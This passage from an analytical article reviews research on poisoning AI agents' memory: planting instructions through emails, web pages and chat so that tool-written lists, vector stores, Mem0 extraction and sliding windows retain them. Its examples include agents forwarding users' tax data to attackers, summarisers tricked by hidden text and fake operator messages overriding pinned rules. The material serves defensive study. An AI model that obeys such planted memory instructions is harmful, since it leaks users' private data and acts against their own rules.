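A poisoned file does nothing until something reads it, so the attack needs both a write and a read. The paper's permissions test shows that limits on writing matter too. When one framework lost permission to write files, the attack could still spread through messages but could no longer persist. Scheduled loading makes the read certain, whereas an agent that opens a file only when it needs it may never open the poisoned one.

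Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed payloads more often when the file went into the user's part of the prompt than when it went into the system prompt, which complicates the argument that stored text gains trust by entering the system prompt. They suggest that models treat text in the user's part as a direct command and give more weight to whatever comes last. They give no figures for the difference, only "high" against "lower". The files also differed in purpose. Those in the user's part included task lists, which an agent is supposed to carry out, while those in the system prompt held things like the agent's identity and policies, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from position alone.

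The finding also doesn't contradict Piet and colleagues, who compare the system prompt with tool results. Text from memory could get more trust than a fresh email in either the system prompt or the tool results.

Zha and Wang report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the payload 100% of the time. Both are older, relatively small models, and Zha and Wang don't give the number of trials behind the percentages. Current models may well do better when writing to memory, but the agent will still read that memory automatically whichever model it uses.

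### Do users check the list?

ChatGPT and Gemini both displayed a notice when an entry was saved, so users could catch a bad entry then as well as by reading through the list. ChatGPT's notice was "Memory updated", and Gemini's included a link to the saved entries.

These features only help if people use them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Microsoft claims that users who suspected manipulation wouldn't know how to check or fix their assistant's memory, but it gives no data, and the same post explains where Copilot users can find their saved memories. Rehberger and Radware tested the products, not how people use them.

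Users may miss a bad entry for several reasons. In the Gemini attack, the notice appeared just after the user typed "yes", so he might easily have taken it for part of what he had agreed to. Rehberger added dozens of false memories to ChatGPT at once, which would make a list tedious to check. When an agent saves something during a scheduled turn, there may be nobody watching.

Embrace The Red recommends that assistants ask for confirmation before they save a memory. The user would then provide a second check before an entry is saved, instead of having to discover it later. This would probably work best if assistants saved memories rarely, since people who see many approval requests a day are likely to stop reading them.

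### Looking for attacks in the tool log

Software could also do some of the checking. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a detector that uses only the log of tool calls. It looks for a session in which the agent recalls something from memory and then sends an email. The attacker's address is in the stored rule, so if the agent can get it only by calling a recall tool, it has to make that call before it can send the attacker anything. The agent called the recall tool first in all 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests, which covered four models and two ways of sending data out, email and document sharing.

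A lot of harmless work looks the same in the log. For example, an agent that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to her makes the same two calls. In tests with 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks. Even if the detector caught all of them, at the lowest of these false-alarm rates it would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real. Leong similarly estimates that at most 3.85% of alarms are real when 1% of sessions are attacks.

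Leong's study first appeared in June 2026. An earlier version recommended using the sequence as a first filter, then checking who would receive the email. The current version withdraws that advice. In Leong's test, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and the two checks together still flagged 45%.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) repeats the objection, citing Leong, and describes false alarms as nearly certain when harmless use follows the same sequence. This is true almost by definition, because the detector flags the sequence whatever its purpose. The range of 24.7% to 57.6% is more informative because it also depends on how often harmless runs contain the sequence.

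This detector has a more basic problem with the kind of list in the Trojan Hippo test, because the program inserts the list automatically and the log contains no recall. The method suits agents that open their memory by tool call, such as OpenClaw or an agent that uses Anthropic's developer tool. Leong points out that operators can also log what the framework retrieves automatically. But if the framework returns the complete list at every turn, a logged read would precede every email, and the sequence would no longer distinguish an attack from normal use.

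The write leaves a trace in the log. Leong also examined a save followed by a send as a warning signal, but its false-alarm rate was 66.7%. The write log is probably more useful for tracing where an entry came from. If the program recorded what the agent had read before each save, an investigator could trace the ZombieAgent rules back to the shared file and find any other entries the agent saved in the same session.

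## What changes when past conversations are searched by similarity?

Searching past conversations by similarity changes the attacker's main obstacle from getting the payload saved, as with a tool-written list, to getting it retrieved. Once the payload is in the indexed text, P(written) is close to 1, but the model sees it again only if a search selects it from everything else in the store. The attacker therefore has to write text that a later message will resemble.

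### How the search works

The embeddings of the chunks and of the user's message are vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. To rank the chunks, the program compares the message's vector $u$ with the vector $v$ of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. The agent then retrieves the $k$ entries with the highest cosine similarity, where $k$ is a fixed number. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned memories, gives this usual definition of top-k retrieval.

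Suppose, unrealistically, that an embedding had only two numbers, one for money and one for travel. The user asks whether she can deduct a work trip from her taxes, and her question has the vector (4, 3). A payload chunk purely about taxes has the vector (1, 0), so its similarity to her question is 4/5, or 0.80. A chunk about the hotel bill from an earlier work trip, at (3, 4), scores 24/25, or 0.96, and ranks above the payload.

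With $k = 8$, the search returns the payload if fewer than eight other chunks score higher. Here are two possible rankings for the same question, with invented scores:

| Place | She has rarely discussed money | She has spent two evenings on her tax return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel bill, 0.96 | Mileage for work trips, 0.97 |
| 2 | **Payload, 0.80** | Hotel bill, 0.96 |
| 3 | Rent increase, 0.71 | Deductible meals, 0.93 |
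| 4 | Flight booking, 0.66 | Last year's return, 0.90 |
| 5 | Packing list, 0.60 | Home office, 0.88 |
| 6 | Restaurant, 0.41 | Freelance income, 0.86 |
| 7 | Gym times, 0.33 | Receipts, 0.84 |
| 8 | Birthday present, 0.30 | Student loan, 0.82 |
| 9, not returned | Recipe, 0.27 | **Payload, 0.80** |

A payload can have the same similarity score in two memory stores but be returned from only one, because in the other the user's own conversations rank above it. The probability that a payload is returned once it has been written therefore depends on the rest of the store, which the attacker can't see.

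A growing store can protect the user because more harmless chunks may outrank the payload. Suppose each harmless chunk has a 0.5% chance of outranking it on a given question, independently of the others. In a store of 1,000 chunks, five would outrank the payload on average, and the search would return it about 87% of the time. With 2,000 chunks, the average would be ten, and the search would return the payload only about 22% of the time. Real conversations cluster by topic, though, so the protection depends on how much the user has said about the subject of the question. The 100 harmless sessions in the Trojan Hippo test were unrelated to the sensitive topic and so were unlikely to outrank the payload, which may be why RAG was still so vulnerable after them.

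The ranking also doesn't depend on when a chunk entered the store, yet Piet and colleagues saw large swings in RAG's success rate when they shuffled the harmless sessions. This may be because the store also contains the agent's replies. When the order changes, the agent retrieves different chunks while it answers and writes different replies, which changes what competes with the payload. A small change in ranking around eighth place can then determine whether the payload is retrieved.

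### Writing text that the search will find

Research on this problem began with document libraries, which a model searches for answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who can add a few texts to such a library, for example by editing Wikipedia, but can't read the rest of it or query the model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. The search has to return the attacker's text for that question, and the text has to convince the model. Zou and colleagues met the first requirement by copying the question to the front of the text, and the second by adding a made-up passage that supports the false answer.

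The attack planted five texts per question in a library of about 2.7 million, each combining a copy of the question with a passage supporting a false answer. The search returned five texts at a time, and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. Without the copied question, the rate fell to 69%, because the search often missed the passages. With only the copied question, the search found the planted texts every time, but the model gave the false answer in just 3% of cases. On a second library, the copied question made no real difference, because the search already found nearly all the passages without it.

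An attacker who writes to someone's inbox can't copy a question that person hasn't asked yet, but text that roughly matches the question may be enough. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. It succeeded 72% of the time against an agent that wrote its own search queries. In both cases, however, the attacker knew exactly what the user wanted to find out, rather than guessing at the subject.

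*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested agent memory with later requests that were close to the payload's goal and others that were far from it. For close requests, both similarity search and a language model choosing which memories to load usually returned the payload. For distant requests, the language model filtered out more payloads than similarity search did. The similarity search had no minimum score, so it always returned its full number of memories, however poor the match. Cutting that number from 15 to 5 substantially reduced off-topic retrieval of payloads meant to change the model's behaviour. Dash and colleagues found that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit.

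The need for a matching topic hardly hinders a data thief. If he wants a user's tax details, he needs the payload to be retrieved when she talks about her taxes, which is when the search is most likely to return it. Most people also bring up taxes at some point. Replacing a list with a searched store does more to hinder an attacker who wants to influence every reply, such as a company that wants its products recommended everywhere.

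Chunking creates another difficulty because it can separate a payload's condition from its action. The chunk with the condition then matches the tax question, but the chunk with the action may contain little more than an email address and not be retrieved. Piet and colleagues' 80-character limit, which sets the chunk size for RAG, makes such splits more likely. They mention that successful attack emails in a few samples averaged more than five times that length, or over 400 characters.

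If chunks contain $C$ characters and don't overlap, a passage of $L$ characters that starts at a random point fits entirely within one chunk with probability

$$\frac{C - L + 1}{C}$$

A 400-character passage has only a 22% chance of fitting whole inside one of the 512-character chunks used in the Trojan Hippo test, while a 150-character rule has a 71% chance. The attacker therefore benefits from keeping the essential rule short, even if the email around it is long. He can also repeat the rule in several places, or mention taxes in both halves so that both chunks may be retrieved. Some systems overlap neighbouring chunks to avoid splitting sentences, which would also help keep his payload intact.

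### From document libraries to an agent's own records

A store of one user's past conversations contains only what has passed through her sessions, so an outsider can get text into it only through her agent, and that text can mislead only her. A document library, by contrast, takes in texts from many people, and one poisoned document can mislead everyone who asks about its subject.

In a document library, poisoned texts usually also have to compete with documents that contain the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among the search results. Zou and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this, since their success rate fell when the search returned more texts than they had planted. By contrast, a planted rule about forwarding messages has no correct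 version to contradict it. Harmless chunks can push the rule out of the search results, but if it is retrieved, one copy may be enough for the attack to work.

Many agents also store records of completed tasks, each pairing a request with the steps that solved it. When a similar request comes in, the agent retrieves the closest records and uses them as examples. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked stores of this kind as well as a document library. Besides direct access to the store, their attacker needs the user's request to contain a trigger phrase that he has designed. He doesn't need to guess a topic, because the phrase in effect creates one. A program looks for a phrase $x$ that solves

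$$\min_x \; -D_{\text{normal}}(x) + \lambda\, D_{\text{own}}(x)$$

$D_{\text{normal}}$ is the average distance between requests containing the phrase and the clusters of normal records. $D_{\text{own}}$ is the average distance of those requests from their own centre, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The program therefore moves all requests with the phrase into a tight group in an otherwise empty region, where the poisoned records are their nearest neighbours. Further conditions keep the phrase readable and make the agent likely to take the harmful action.

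The attack worked even in a store of 23,000 records. Piet and colleagues cite a success rate above 80%, which appears in the summary of *AgentPoison*, but the paper's detailed results show that 81.2% is the average rate of retrieval. The attacker achieved the intended harm in 62.6% of cases. It would also be difficult to get a user of a personal assistant to type a particular phrase.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) did without both of these advantages in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, an ordinary user of a shared memory asks a hospital's agent about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent looks up B and stores the request with its reasoning. The user then repeats the request with shorter and shorter notes, and the agent keeps copying its earlier answers. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary-looking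 request about A, paired with reasoning for looking up B. When a doctor asks about A, her request closely matches the stored one. A leftover note would weaken this match, because the search compares requests.

The attacker in *MemoryGraft* (2025) has access closer to that of someone who can only send email. He puts invented records of past successes in a file that the agent will read, such as a software project's README. The agent saves these records, retrieves them when it gets a similar task, and imitates the unsafe procedure they describe. The attack requires neither a trigger phrase nor direct access to the memory store. A filter that searches for commands might also miss the records because they look like examples.

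*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned memories, sorts attacks by how they get the poisoned record retrieved. Some, such as AgentPoison, rely on an optimised trigger. Others, such as MINJA, make the poisoned record resemble the requests the agent normally gets. Many more attackers can use the second approach, but the poisoned record then competes directly with legitimate ones.

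### Do legitimate memories crowd out the attack?

Across six combinations of agent, model and dataset, Dong and colleagues got the agent to produce the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of their attack requests. The attack then succeeded on 76.8% of the victims' requests. But the stores started nearly empty, with four records for the healthcare agent and none for the others. The main healthcare runs included 15 attack requests and 50 harmless ones, so poisoned records made up more than a fifth of the store even without counting the shortened repeats. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that almost any attack did well against the healthcare agent's four-record store, and had enlarged it to 700 records to make their test harder.

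In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how much MINJA depends on these conditions, which they call idealised. They used a healthcare agent, one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attacker's note. The basic test started with an empty memory store. The attacker made two requests, and someone then asked an ordinary question about the victim's last stay in intensive care. They repeated this with six legitimate records already in the store, two about the victim and four about other health questions. They also varied how many requests the attacker made and how many records the agent retrieved.

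| Records at the start | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection / attack success | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: injection / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100% / 62% | 100% / 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% / 6.67% | 99.95% / 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% / 6% | 99% / 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% / 20% | 93.94% / 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% / 38% | 97.87% / 27.27% |

Six legitimate records cut the attack's success rate from 62% to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama. The two records about the victim could fill two of the three retrieval places. Doubling the attack requests didn't help the attack, but retrieving more records did.

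The last row suggests that legitimate memories help in a second way. Six initial records and four attack requests make about ten records, so a search for ten returns roughly the whole store, and legitimate records no longer displace the poisoned ones. Yet the attack succeeded much less often than with an empty store. The model presumably often followed the correct examples returned alongside the poisoned ones, which lowers P(acted on | returned).

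The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table. With 50 variants, every percentage should be a multiple of 2, but 26.67% and 6.67% correspond to 4 and 1 out of 15. If there were only 15 runs, the 95% interval for the 6.67% is about 1% to 30%. That is still below the interval for 62% of 50 runs, which is 48% to 74%, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

A more important limitation is that Sunil and colleagues didn't use embeddings. Their agent ranked records by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Adding a 100-character note increases that distance by about 100, but it might change an embedding only slightly. Their attack was also weaker than the original, because all of its stored requests still contained a note, while Dong and colleagues kept shortening the note until it was gone. A complete MINJA attack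 on a store with embeddings would probably have done better against the same six records.

PoisonedRAG worked in libraries with millions of texts, so size alone doesn't support Sunil and colleagues' expectation that attacks would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. Dong and colleagues also raised the number of harmless requests, none of which mentioned the victim, from 25 to 100. MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it hardly changed for a shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suggest that requests in the first set are short and similarly phrased for all patients, so records about other patients can easily outrank the poisoned ones.

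For a personal assistant, the protection is therefore weakest when a user first raises a subject. She has no earlier conversations about it that could be retrieved instead of the payload, and she is probably about to explain her circumstances in full.

### Finding a payload in the store

Users usually can't look through a vector index. A developer could display the text of each chunk, but thousands of overlapping topics and half-sentences would be much harder to check than a short list of memories.

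Dong and colleagues found that malicious and harmless records lay so close together in the embedding space that simple similarity filters couldn't separate them. This is expected, because the attack depends on making the poisoned record look like a normal request.

Showing the user which chunks the search returned for a particular reply would be more practical. She could read eight chunks in a few minutes, and a rule about forwarding her messages would stand out. To prevent a theft, though, the program would have to show them before the agent sends anything.

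## What changes when a second model decides what to store?

With extraction memory, an attacker has to get text past a second model, which writes down what seems worth keeping. That model can leave a payload out, but it can also rewrite the payload to look less like an attack.

### How Mem0 chooses its facts

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe two phases. In the first, the extraction model $\phi$ receives four inputs and returns a set of facts $F$:

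$$F = \phi(s, h, u, a)$$

Here $u$ is the user's latest message, $a$ is the agent's reply, and $h$ contains the messages just before them (ten in the paper's tests). The summary $s$ covers the whole conversation, and a separate process updates it periodically. The model takes its facts from $u$ and $a$ and uses $h$ and $s$ as context.

An attacker who can only send email therefore has to get his text into $a$, unless the developer also passes tool results to Mem0. The payload could also end up in the summary $s$, in which case the extraction model would read it again with every later exchange. This follows from the design, but the paper doesn't test it.

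In the second phase, Mem0 looks up the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and the model chooses one of four operations. ADD stores the new fact, UPDATE adds its details to an existing one, DELETE removes a stored fact that the new one contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. An attacker might be able to exploit DELETE, for example by claiming that the user's accountant has a new address, which could lead the model to delete the real one. DELETE helps the user less, because she is unlikely to contradict a planted rule she doesn't know about.

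Yang and colleagues tested a different path through the Mem0 package, one that only adds new facts and may skip duplicates. Because this path doesn't erase existing facts, a stranger's claim can't remove a true one, but the claim also remains after a later correction. The search also differs, returning up to 20 facts and combining embeddings with keyword matching and a search for entities, such as people or companies. A payload that names the user's bank could therefore be retrieved largely because of the name. Yang and colleagues describe only the configuration they ran, so current installations may not all work this way. But "Mem0" covers at least two designs, and an attack result for one may not hold for the other.

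### What rewriting does to a payload

Suppose an email tells the agent to forward whatever the user writes about her taxes to an address at "Northgate Compliance". Here are some invented examples of what an extraction model might store:

| Stored text | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The attack fails |
| "User received an email from Northgate Compliance." | The instruction is gone |
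| "User has a contact at Northgate Compliance." and, separately, "Tax messages need forwarding." | A search may return one without the other |
| "User forwards her tax messages to Northgate Compliance," with the address | The attack survives and looks like the user's own habit |

In the last case, the user would have been better off if the memory had stored the email word for word. The email had a sender and contained a command addressed to an assistant, and either might have led the agent's model to treat it as untrusted. The stored fact has neither, so a filter that searches for commands won't catch it. Unless the developer separately records where each fact came from, nothing in memory shows that a stranger supplied it.

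In tests with ordinary payloads, Mem0 stored some trace of the text in 60.75% of runs, the lowest rate of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues compared. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0's extraction model may have abstracted the instruction away. Rewriting may also have weakened the payloads that were stored. When a later session retrieved one from Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's goal about 14% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% on the other systems.

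A language model then revised the payloads, using a description of each memory system and feedback from trial runs. On Mem0, the share of runs that stored a trace rose to 77.42%, and the agent acted on a retrieved payload about 29% of the time.

The choice of model matters too. Yang and colleagues tuned the payloads against GPT-5.6-Luna and then ran them with other models, changing the agent's model and the memory's model together. Mem0 stored a trace in 71% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini and 94% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of this difference may come from how the agents worded their replies, but it is large enough that a result for one extraction model does not reliably predict the result for another.

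### MemPoison

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack designed specifically to survive extraction. In July, Gao and colleagues published a separate paper, also called *MemPoison*. According to Yang and colleagues, the July paper shows that checks made when records are stored can admit records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or a later event triggers them.

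The attacker in the May paper talks to the agent, for example in a workplace chat where everyone shares one assistant and one memory. For assistants that keep a separate memory for each user, Wang and colleagues also describe planting the text through web pages and emails, but their experiments plant it through dialogue. The later request must also contain a trigger phrase, which they suggest the attacker could hide in a document that the user asks about.

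Wang and colleagues found three ways extraction breaks attacks that rely on a trigger. The extraction model may drop the trigger as meaningless, store the trigger and the payload as separate facts, or reword the trigger so that later requests no longer match it. MemPoison joins the trigger and payload into one connected statement. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged. A program then tunes the trigger so that requests containing it retrieve the poisoned fact and other requests don't.

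The tests used a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Each had 2,000 harmless memories and normally one poisoned one. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer followed the payload. These are the success rates in percent, in the order personal / medical / financial:

| Attack | RAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to dialogue | 72 / 51 / 43 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| MINJA | 45 / 6 / 29 | 3 / 3 / 14 |
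| MemPoison's trigger, simply placed next to the payload | 91 / 48 / 65 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MemPoison | 99 / 94 / 92 | 95 / 94 / 91 |

The last two attacks use the same trigger. Mem0 completely stopped the one that just placed the trigger next to the payload, but had almost no effect on the one that connected them with a natural sentence.

When Wang and colleagues sent the payload alone, without a trigger, Mem0 stored it in 97% to 100% of attempts, so it wasn't rejecting payloads for being harmful. This version of the attack never succeeded, because requests containing the trigger didn't retrieve the payload. The attacker was speaking in the user's role, so Mem0 might treat the same false claim differently if it came from an email.

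The zeros probably overstate how well extraction protects an agent. In all of these tests, attacks succeeded no more often than their poisoned facts ranked first in the search, which suggests the agent received only the top result. When the trigger was simply placed beside the payload, Mem0 still stored both in about half of the attempts, but the search never ranked the poisoned fact first. An agent that retrieves 10 or 20 facts might have received some of the poisoned ones. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings, and they expect that adding keyword matching could make MemPoison less effective.

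After 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, the attack still worked 90% to 95% of the time, depending on whether the system was merging, updating or forgetting memories. Wang and colleagues also tested a defence in which another model paraphrased every new memory and every request. This cut the success rates of AgentPoison and the simple version to 4% or less, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

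### MemMorph

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses poisoned memories to change which tool an agent chooses. In one example, an agent should inspect a server's logs but shuts the server down instead. Each Mem0 store began with 300 harmless records, and the attacker added three. One reads like a technical fact, one like an incident report and one like a company policy, and all three favour the risky tool. The attack needs no trigger phrase, because any request on the subject can retrieve the records.

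These records already resemble what a memory system keeps, so the extraction model is unlikely to change them. They also support each other. When Zhang and colleagues used three records of the same kind, the success rate dropped from 78.6% to 59.4%.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of tasks. Averaged over the models, MemMorph succeeded 78%, 59% and 75% of the time, while the strongest of four earlier attacks reached 63%, 41% and 49%. Two of those four, PoisonedRAG and an attack that appends optimised strings of text, also poisoned the memory, and the other two put instructions in the tool descriptions. The paper's headline figure of 85.9% is its best single result, with Claude Opus 4.1. Zhang and colleagues don't compare these rates with an unpoisoned agent's, so some of the risky choices may not be due to the attack.

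In all of these tests the attacker wrote directly to the store, so the results provide little evidence about whether extraction would have kept the attacker's records out. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately with four models. The attacker posed as an ordinary user and delivered the records in conversation, and the attack's success rate fell by 9.9% on average.

Another test removed the component that keeps the tuned wording coherent. Without it, the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time with direct access to the store, but only 16.8% when the text had to pass through extraction. The full attack fell from 78.6% to 71.4% under the same conditions. Extraction therefore cut the success rate by about two thirds without the coherence component and by less than a tenth with it.

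The attacker has an important advantage because he knows how the memory module works and can run a copy of it. This is realistic for an open-source package such as Mem0 but less so for a company's private system. The extraction model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might respond differently. A fuller store reduced the attack's success rate somewhat, to 43.1% with 2,000 harmless records.

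### Giving orders to the summariser

MemPoison and MemMorph disguise their text as something worth remembering. An attacker can also give the second model direct instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, using a travel assistant it built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. At the end of each session, Bedrock had a language model summarise the conversation, then added the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. The attacker therefore had to get the payload past the summariser, but once it was stored, it reached later sessions without a search having to find it.

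In the demonstration, the user asks the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page contains hidden text, formatted so that the summarising model mistakes part of it for its own instructions. The assistant answers normally, because the text isn't aimed at the model that handles the conversation. When the session ends, the summary includes the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, "validation goal". Several days later, the user asks the assistant to book a trip. It makes the booking and also uses its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server.

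The summariser received the full text of the web page as a tool result, so the attack didn't depend on the assistant repeating the payload in its reply. Bedrock's default prompt also made the summariser less likely to leave anything out, because it included the instruction "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation".

Unit 42 showed that the attack could work but didn't measure how often. It used Amazon's Nova Premier model and left Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional set of filters, switched off. Amazon replied that the Guardrails filter against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, but it gives no test results with them switched on.

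### Does extraction work as a filter?

Extraction stops many attacks, but it does best against attacks that weren't designed for it. AgentPoison and MINJA were written for memories that store records unchanged, and their near-zero success rates on Mem0 show that an attacker can't simply reuse them. The results for MemPoison and MemMorph show that most of the protection disappears when the attacker takes extraction into account. Similarly, in the email-assistant test, emails tuned for Mem0 and the model in use mostly worked, while those reused on GPT-5 failed.

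Extraction is a weak filter because the model is asked to pick out what is worth remembering, and a planted preference can easily qualify. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check each record for signs of manipulation before storage. This was more useful than extraction alone. It lowered MemMorph's success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%, but wrongly rejected 4.3% of harmless records. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a current one might do better.

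Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in Hermes, an agent in which the same model answers the user and writes the memories. The attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. With Claude Opus 4.6, Hermes stored it in 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%. When Claude only answered from memories that a separate system had written, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help more when a model decides what to store than when it uses memories already stored.

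Most other models were not this cautious. Hermes stored the recommendation in 83% of attempts with GPT-5.4 and in 88% to 100% with the remaining five models. The two tests with Claude also used different agents, so Claude's role doesn't fully explain the gap between 12% and 88%. Still, developers may be tempted to use a cheap model for extraction, because extraction runs on every exchange. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. If Wang and colleagues are right, a cheap model would put weaker judgment at the step where a more careful model would help most.

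## Does a sliding window forget an attack?

A sliding window keeps the recent history word for word and cuts only the oldest tokens. An injected email is therefore in the context of the agent's model at every turn, whatever the topic, until later text pushes it out. P(returned | written) is 1 until then and 0 afterwards.

The window does forget an attack, then, but only when it forgets everything else from the same time.

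### How long a payload lasts

If the window holds $W$ tokens and each session adds $s$ tokens, a payload lasts about $W/s$ sessions. For example, at 5,000 tokens a session, a 128,000-token window holds about 25 sessions and a million-token window about 200. The real numbers would be somewhat lower because the system prompt and tool descriptions also take up space.

Suppose the user has three sessions a day and talks about her taxes once a year. The payload would last about eight days in the smaller window and 67 days in the larger one. If the attacker's email arrived on a random day, the chance that the tax conversation would fall within that time is about 2% for the smaller window and 18% for the larger. An attacker can improve these odds by writing in tax season or by sending the email again. The agent may also reread the old email when it next goes through the inbox.

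Two results from the Trojan Hippo test seem to conflict here. The attack on the sliding window still worked in most cases after 100 harmless sessions. But Piet and colleagues also tested whether the agent could recall a fact from before roughly a million tokens of other text, and the same backend almost always failed:

| Backend | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: long-term recall | GPT-5-mini: long-term recall |
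|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit tool memory | 65% | 50% |
| Mem0 | 90% | 75% |
| RAG | 100% | 100% |
| Sliding window | 0% | 5% |

The simplest explanation is the amount of text. The recall test added enough to push the fact out of the window. Piet and colleagues don't say how many tokens the 100 harmless sessions took, but the attack could hardly have worked so often if the payload had left the window. The sessions must have averaged less than 10,000 tokens each to fit in Gemini's window of about a million, which is plausible for everyday chats. GPT-5-mini's window is smaller, so the sessions must have been even shorter for the payload to stay in it.

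It's also possible that part of the old text was still there and the model couldn't find the fact in it. The paper doesn't separate the two causes. But Gemini with the sliding window scored 100% on all six other kinds of task, so it had no general difficulty using its history.

Piet and colleagues didn't run the attack across a million tokens. If they had, the payload would presumably have disappeared along with the fact. A developer who enlarges the window so that the agent remembers a user's preferences for longer also keeps every payload in the window for longer.

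### Payloads that renew themselves

The estimate of $W/s$ sessions assumes that the payload enters the window once. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a payload that re-enters the window repeatedly (their attack is unrelated to Radware's ZombieAgent). Their agent could search the web, read pages and run commands. The attacker's page contained an instruction to read the same page again in every later round, and each visit put a fresh copy of the payload at the recent end of the window.

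The agent first worked through three rounds of tasks that led it to the page, then 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Four ordinary kinds of injection disappeared once the window filled up, but the self-renewing payload remained in every round.

This is direct evidence that an attack can survive truncation if it is renewed, though the test conditions were easy. The window was short enough to fill within the experiment, and both models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, come from their makers' smaller, faster lines. The agent also had to visit the same site in every round, which would be easy to notice in a log.

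A larger window would let the attacker renew the payload less often. If the agent renews it in a given session with probability $p$, and the window holds $n$ sessions, the payload disappears only after $n$ sessions in a row without a renewal. If sessions were independent, the chance that a particular copy left the window without being replaced would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is about 7% for 25 sessions and practically zero for 200, though a model that refuses once may well refuse every time.

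The Trojan Hippo payload contains no instruction to renew itself, but obeying it might have a similar effect. The agent's reply about the "logged" inquiry goes into the recent history, and a model that later reads it may continue the pattern even after the original email has left the window. This is an inference from the design, and neither paper tested it.

### What else falls out of the window

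Truncation also removes instructions that protect the user. Suppose she tells the agent never to email anyone outside her company, and the attacker's email arrives ten sessions later. The program cuts the oldest text first, so her rule leaves the window ten sessions before the payload does. During those ten sessions, the agent has the attacker's instruction but not hers. An attacker could probably push her rule out sooner with a very long document that ends with the payload.

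*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after a program has shortened their history. Each of the nine tasks stated a rule, added a long stretch of harmless work and then requested an action that the rule forbade. Seven models never broke the rule when they could see the full history, but they broke it 38% of the time when the program kept only the most recent text. Keeping the oldest turn as well brought the rate back to 0%, which the design nearly guaranteed because that turn contained the rule.

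Models that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time. Truncation mostly returns an agent to how it would have behaved without the rule, so losing a rule matters most when the model wouldn't follow it by default.

Most agent programs can avoid this for the system prompt by pinning it, which means keeping it in place and shortening only the rest. In a test with three models that summarised the history, a rule in the system prompt lost none of its effect. Violations of the same rule were 50 percentage points higher when it came as a user's instruction, 45 points higher as a memory entry and 33 points higher as a tool result. When Chen's program copied such rules back into the context after every summary, violations fell to 0%. This added about 47 tokens.

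A sliding window never drops pinned text. If a program pins the system prompt and inserts a tool-written memory list there, a poisoned entry stays as long as the list does. Keeping the oldest turn would likewise preserve a payload that arrived in it. Chen also got around pinning by putting a fake operator message in the recent history, which said that a new policy replaced the pinned ones. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a label stating that conversation couldn't override the pinned rules lowered this only to 10%.

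### Agents that summarise a full window

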